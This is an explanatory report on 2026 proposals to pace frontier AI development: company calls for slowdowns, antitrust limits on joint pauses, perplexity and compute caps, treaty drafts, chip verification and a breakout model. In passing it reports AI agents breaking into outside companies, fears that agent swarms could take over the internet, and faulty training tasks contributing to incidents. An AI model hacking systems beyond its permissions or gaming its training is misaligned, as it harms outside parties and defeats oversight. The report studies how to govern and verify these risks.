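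In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. On the same day, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

Amodei published his own call on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

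1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did. The other two steps were proposals. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), but their support did not bind their companies.

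On 29 September the heads of the leading companies met President Trump, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", which means courts cannot enforce it. Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing, so it hardly limited development. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". No Chinese developer took part.

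By the end of November, Amodei was addressing legislators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic announced several voluntary steps along with the essay.

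Amodei also wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. These positions are compatible, since a company can want the option to pause without wanting to pause now. But a rival deciding whether to rely on the June offer would have good reason to ask which position Anthropic would act on.

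### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

Amodei's second step raises a problem under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyzes how this ban applies to an agreement to pause.

The ban covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to stop does not violate it. When competitors agree on something, courts usually weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they refuse to consider any justification. Price-fixing is one, and limiting output is another, because buyers pay more when all the sellers supply less. AI companies that agreed to stop developing and releasing models would be limiting output, at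 least in form.

Courts sometimes make an exception and consider the reasons for an agreement between competitors. The Supreme Court did this in 1984 for a limit on televised college football games, because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some things, but it still struck the limit down. If a court considered AI companies' reasons for slowing down together, they would probably argue that racing is unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from these companies, but the companies cannot count on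 that.

The features that would make a pause work also increase its legal risk. In the earlier model, rivals keep a limit when each expects the others to discover a breach and respond to it. A serious pause therefore needs firm commitments, notifications, inspections and consequences for cheating, and a prosecutor could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. This overlap is to be expected, since part of that model came from Ivaldi and colleagues' study of how firms sustain high prices, and antitrust law exists to stop firms from doing so.

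| Form of pause | Agreement between rivals | Antitrust risk | What holds a company to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | None | Low | Its own policy and public pressure |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | Arguable | Moderate | The contract with the auditor |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | Yes | High, possibly illegal per se | The agreement |
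| A law requires the pause | None needed | Very low | The state |

The auditor-run version comes from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. An auditor tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If one fails, its developer stops work on it, and the auditor tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The companies never sign anything with each other, which helps them in court. But one company's failed test still stops work on another company's product, and American courts have found conspiracies among firms that dealt only with a common middleman. In one case, Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one by one, to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs.

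Even a company acting alone can face legal trouble for what it says. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, alleging that it had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Anthropic's public offer to stop if others stop has a similar form, although Anthropic tied it to safety and to a verification system that nobody had built.

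The president's approval would not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from government officials gave them no immunity. Private plaintiffs can also sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general need not follow a lenient federal policy. As Felstead points out, years of litigation might deter even a company that would eventually win.

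The Justice Department and the FTC, which have been reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. That would reduce the risk of federal enforcement but would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they might use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

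### What Anthropic gave up and how much time it bought

Anthropic's voluntary steps avoid the antitrust problem because it acted alone. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

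He considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, for example.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 percent of its length, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the postponed run should start from better ones.

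Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. This wait is much shorter than six weeks, but it recurs with every such model and delays when each one can speed up work on the next. Lifland gives these median estimates for two milestones, with wide uncertainty around each.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
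|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Those for 60 to 90 days generously assume that a rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland welcomes the waits but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

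Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic is holding back. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would surely expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Evaluators inside the company could find out by looking at what its computers were doing.

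Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for evaluators from several organisations to monitor how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first results show how hard it will be to satisfy rivals. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers catch up.

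This secrecy does not necessarily prevent verification. New START's inspectors could count warheads without seeing their design. AI evaluators could likewise confirm that a company had kept to a limit without revealing its methods, if the limit were as easy to check as a warhead count. But a judgement about how much AI has accelerated research is much harder to accept without seeing the evidence.

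Rivals have done less that could count as matching Anthropic's step. Altman said in July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company withdrew the research prototype involved. Those were responses to an accident, and OpenAI had to contain the damage whatever its competitors did. Google, Meta and xAI accepted the principle of outside evaluators when they signed the September accord. Anthropic had made some temporary changes of pace before Amodei's first essay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

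### How to measure progress, and when to stop

A shared limit needs a quantity that every company can measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen before. A language model reads a text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over N tokens is

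L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so L is also called log-perplexity. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a loss of 0.70 has a perplexity of about 2, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, even though it would show competitors where the company stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's models would have taken eleven months to cross that range at the old rate and need about seven weeks at the new one.

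He wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit on loss. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5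 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

A company could also cheat easily, by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might be allowed under the limit. They think a limit on perplexity would be useful, but less useful than other ways of slowing down.

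Kaplan's third worry was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit covered only pretraining. He thinks this may be more dangerous because Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

The two companies' figures are not yet comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1.4 on the same word. A model that splits the word into two tokens records a loss of 0.7 per token, while one that splits it into three records about 0.47 and looks much better, though its prediction is no more accurate. Measuring the loss per character on a common text would fix this. The text would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train on it, which means an outside body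 would probably have to run the test.

According to *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these problems seem manageable, and Kaplan still considers loss a far better guide to capability than training compute. He would also measure a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring and its contribution to AI research.

Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the companies disagree on when to slow down and on how to measure progress. Pachocki wants developers to stop at a set point until they reach a safety milestone. Anthropic's proposals rely more on time. A company would wait a set number of days after each major advance, then continue unless a regulator extended the wait. The history of biology supports Pachocki's approach, since the recombinant DNA pause depended on an assessment of the hazards, while the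 less successful flu pause of 2012 had only a time limit. But if nobody knows how to reach the milestone, the halt could become indefinite, which Amodei has rejected. Companies would also have an incentive to claim they had reached it.

The proposals also differ in their legal risk. Pachocki writes of developers jointly setting norms and committing to common limits. Kaplan describes the same idea as something each laboratory could adopt on its own. That form carries the least antitrust risk under the Sherman Act, but it is also the easiest to abandon.

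### Do the calls protect the companies that make them?

Critics suspect the leading companies of trying to keep competitors out. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing of the June offer, which came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. The critics' suspicion gained some support in September, when Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

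Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as replying that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Under the proposed law, companies would also stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every regulation. An incumbent that wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic also lost time against OpenAI and Google, its closest competitors, by delaying.

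This answers the charge about motives better than the one about effects. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a large company relatively little, while a newcomer might struggle to pay for them. Who benefits also depends on the form of the limit. If all developers must stop at the same level of capability, the leader stops first and the others can catch up, as the Soviet Union did with the United States in launchers before it accepted a ceiling. A waiting period of equal length for everyone delays the followers as much as the leader, so it tends to preserve their order. Anthropic favours the waiting period, so its critics have a case about the effects, whatever its motives.

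## Proposed treaties to cap AI training and ways to check them

A waiting period written into American law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not their Chinese rivals. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, while Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A slowdown lasting many years would far outlast that lead, so it would need China's agreement.

Two groups have worked out in detail what the two governments could agree on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to wipe out humanity. It has drafted a treaty that could halt frontier training for decades. The AI Futures Project has published a scenario called Plan A, in which AI keeps improving, but more slowly and under joint supervision.

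### What the MIRI draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft agreement, which has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through a council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. The draft measures training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

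| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

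The cap is deliberately below the current frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They add a separate rule for older models because 50 to 100 had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so a treaty could not withdraw them, but it could stop developers from improving them much.

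Enforcing the cap would require knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to house every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, while a thousand would perform 10²⁴ in twelve days. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Each member would give the technical body a register of chip locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days ahead.

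The draft also bans research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea". Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

A member that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection. The accused country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw because these two countries are the best able to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same problem with Security Council vetoes, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let the accused state refuse an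 inspection.

The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects. It also lets members act on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions but could escalate to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but it is hard to imagine either superpower keeping that promise after the other had bombed its data centres.

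Countries outside the treaty would face similar pressure. MIRI says in a separate post that members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them, and could ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens would not be allowed to help with banned research anywhere in the world. Countries that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get technical help. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. MIRI concedes that outsiders could eventually make up for having fewer chips by improving their methods, but thinks this would take many years.

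### How Plan A differs

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explain that the pause comes only in the mid-2030s, when AI can already match top human experts at lower cost and the economy has changed enormously.

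Plan A would also try to slow the discovery of better methods, but it would let computing power keep growing, so most progress would come from more chips. This makes some sense for verification, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. The plan would make AI research public so that no company could hide a breakthrough. It would also put each side's newest computers within the other's reach, so that a government that broke the deal would risk losing its own. Scher and colleagues mention similar safeguards, such as off switches that each side could use on the other's chips, but leave them out of their draft.

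Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether research should be open. One argued that somebody would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, either could secretly use it. Kokotajlo objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Which side is right depends mostly on whether such a method exists. If dangerous AI always needs a large data centre, inspectors could control most of what published research makes possible. If modest hardware is enough, publication could be disastrous, though secrecy might only postpone the problem.

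The AI Futures Project also includes a version of MIRI's approach as "Plan S", which it considers a serious proposal and possibly better than Plan A.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Both plans rely on a supply chain with very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could track new chips from production to a declared data centre.

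China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to cover. Taiwan could hardly sign the treaty, because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Sales records would reveal most of them, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

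A site of that size is difficult to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Developers may also be able to train one model across several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore put more trust in tracking chips than in searching for secret buildings.

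### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether anyone is using it for banned training. The operator could keep a record of every job. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to check the records, then add up any computing time left unexplained.

A violation would need very little unexplained chip time. Ten thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, or 0.3 percent of a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 percent of the chips' time. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage error can hide enough plutonium for a bomb. Rerunning jobs also requires a computing centre that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

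They see more promise in slowing the connections between groups of chips. Many chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model answering questions sends out only text. Slow connections would therefore hamper training but barely affect ordinary use. Inspectors would need to visit the site but would not need to see the company's code.

Employees might notice violations that instruments miss. The MIRI draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent people from reporting violations, sets up anonymous channels, and requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, but only 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Whistleblowers in AI would have to come forward much sooner, because there could be far less time to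 respond.

| Method | When it could be ready | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | Now, if the host agrees | Undeclared sites |
| Satellites and electricity records | Now | Smaller sites |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Soon, with access to the factories | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Now | Small or closely guarded projects |
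| Slow connections between chips | Soon, with minor changes to equipment | Training methods that exchange less data |
| Rerunning recorded jobs | After building a centre that all sides trust | Work left out of the records |
| Secure monitoring devices added to chips | Under two years to design and test, then time to install | Tampering by a skilled state |
| Chips that report their own location or use | Two to five years for strong versions | Older chips and tampering |

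Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. A government that wanted a treaty soon would therefore have to let in more foreign inspectors than one that could wait for better devices. It is not clear that the wait is getting shorter. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on self-reporting chips since the estimate of two to five years, made more than a year earlier.

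These methods mainly detect the training of new models. It is much harder to tell whether somebody is using a finished model for forbidden research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this hardly mattered, because the models of the time did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. But by September 2026 AI agents were putting in more workdays at OpenAI than people were. A treaty signed now would have to include monitoring of how developers use their existing models, which would be more intrusive, according to the draft.

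### How better methods erode a compute cap

A fixed cap would become less strict as methods improve, even with perfect inspections. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C permits what once took C × gᵗ. The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of threefold yearly progress, but the rate may be higher. The rate of 1.5 only illustrates how much strict limits on research might slow progress.

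| Years after the cap begins | Progress of 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

At sixfold progress, developers could after three years build models within the cap that once took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. If a cap were adopted at that point, developers could again build models of similar ability after about two and a half years at sixfold progress, a little over four years at threefold progress, and more than eleven years at the slowest rate in the table.

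Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. But a low cap might itself slow progress. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on scale or computing power. If that is right, developers under the cap would find new methods more slowly and gain less from them.

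The MIRI draft allows the head of the technical body to lower the cap immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either superpower could restore the higher cap by blocking approval. Each reduction also requires monitoring smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not want anybody to monitor those.

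This is their main reason for restricting research, since a discovery that nobody makes, or that doesn't spread, can't weaken the cap. They would start with funding and publication, because most researchers want a legal job and recognition for their work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred matter most. Governments could interview these people and track where they work. This would probably expose a large secret programme, but it could miss a few people with ordinary equipment and would reveal little about research done by AI agents.

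Critics of Plan A have called even chip tracking a "global panopticon". Alexander rejects this charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Other industries already accept close supervision. American nuclear plants each have two resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate unless an inspector is there. The objection is stronger against the research limits, which would require governments to watch individual scientists and restrict what they publish.

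### When to relax the limit, and how to leave

Under most proposals, AI development is expected to resume one day. Finke assesses possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can see that developers have met them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

A fixed term is easy to check, but its end date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies expecting the limit to expire would also spend the time preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict because, for example, they worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or are more cautious than the experts.

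The experts could answer narrower questions instead, such as whether anyone can still trick a model into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to do this, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

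Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This plan has two weaknesses. First, a government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the approval of only some members might be enough, which would help. Second, at sixfold yearly progress, a fixed cap would become nearly 7,800 times looser over five years without any vote to relax it. The MIRI draft has no end date and would last until researchers had, among other things, a record of several years of solving AI safety problems.

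Finke would also let a member leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke reasons that a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to match the leaders and begin to build a data centre, and members would need to be free to resume their own work before it caught up. The fastest builder of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice should be no longer than that. It might need to be shorter if builders become faster, or if a lower cap lets an outsider catch up with a smaller data centre. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which roughly seven in ten had longer notice periods. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

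The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, mainly to protect other countries from the one that leaves. That country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines before the year was up. A shorter notice period would let a member respond sooner to a country outside the treaty. Neither length would help much against a superpower that kept its chips, since a thousand H100s could pass the cap in under two weeks. No one could force the United States or China to give up its chips without risking war.

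### Where the United States and China stand

President Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By China's account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

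An incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not limit training. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with steps like this one. Next, the two governments would tell each other about their data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only then would they negotiate a cap.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts see a shared risk but also looming competition. A treaty may still be practical, because the United States and China could start the process themselves, and they and a few allies control nearly all the important chip factories. China might also like the terms, since a cap below both countries' best models would stop them at the same level. The Soviet Union accepted missile ceilings only once it had roughly caught up. But stopping at the same level makes the deal less attractive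 to the United States, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead.

The sceptical case is stronger for now. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. He reports that its authors, who want the agreement, give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Together these figures imply a 2 to 8 percent chance that a deal is made and stays sound for a decade. Rodriguez and Cox, who also want the agreement, give a slightly more hopeful range of 5 to 20 percent for the plan or something like it.

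In the scenario, the American government changes its mind after several alarming advances in AI convince it that events are out of control. In reality, the break-ins of July 2026 led to calls for a slowdown, but two months later the two presidents agreed only on a channel for incidents. Lifland thinks an American pause would show China that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. But China might take a pause less seriously if it saw the United States preparing to hold it back.

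## How growing computing power shortens an AI pause

Plan A would stop AI models from improving for several years while data centres kept growing. The new chips could serve customers and support safety research, but either government could also use them to break out of the pause in secret. Gan, an economist, models such a pause between two countries and finds that the time available to respond to a breakout shrinks every month, even if both sides comply. In the main example, after month 18.9, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

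### Why a later breakout succeeds sooner

The model has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can do all the work of a machine-learning engineer, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already discovered. If G is the gap between them, the follower's monthly progress is

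a + δG,

where a is its own research and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan fits δ at 10.6 percent, so copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

Suppose the leader stops and the follower carries on. Copying slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy, and it would never quite close the gap by itself. The follower's own research has to cover the last stretch. If a stayed constant, the follower would draw level after

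ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months, which is always longer than its original lag. Gan sets the starting figure at 12 months. This follows the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of the country's own research. A follower that starts cheating 12 months into the pause therefore has four times the computing power it had at the start, and its own research runs twice as fast. The gap is unchanged because neither country has advanced during the pause, but the follower now closes it in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up the follower's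 own research but not its copying.

A detection standard can thus become useless even if nobody changes it. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would be in time if it began on the first day of the pause, but more than a month late if it began in month 12.

Yet the two countries would have good reason to want a long pause. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race, 27 percent after a joint 12-month pause and 2.3 percent after a joint 36-month pause. These figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale also ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent even after a 24-month pause.

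### How much monitoring deters, and how much both sides will buy

Gan gives each country a score of C = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it cheats and the rival fails to respond in time, R = 1.0 if both race, and S = 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. These scores assume that survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries expect to split equally unless one advances alone. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, for example, each scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

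Monitoring uncovers a breakout at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that it finds nothing during a window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheat who escapes detection scores T, and one who is caught scores R, because the rival restarts its own programme. Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

This rearranges to e^(−mw) ≤ (C−R)/(T−R). Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

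m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T−R)/(C−R)].

A larger ξ means a stronger temptation to cheat. With Gan's scores, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A 12-month window then requires 0.032 findings a month, and halving the window doubles that rate.

Each country also has to pay for the monitoring. Its bill is ηm, with η set at 27, and it will refuse the agreement if C − ηm is less than the R it could get by racing. The most that both will accept is therefore

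m ≤ (C−R)/η = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

A pause can satisfy both limits only if ξ/w is no greater than (C−R)/η. The shortest workable window is

w = ξη/(C−R) = 0.383 × 27/1.5 ≈ 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Findings a month needed to deter | Each country's score after paying |
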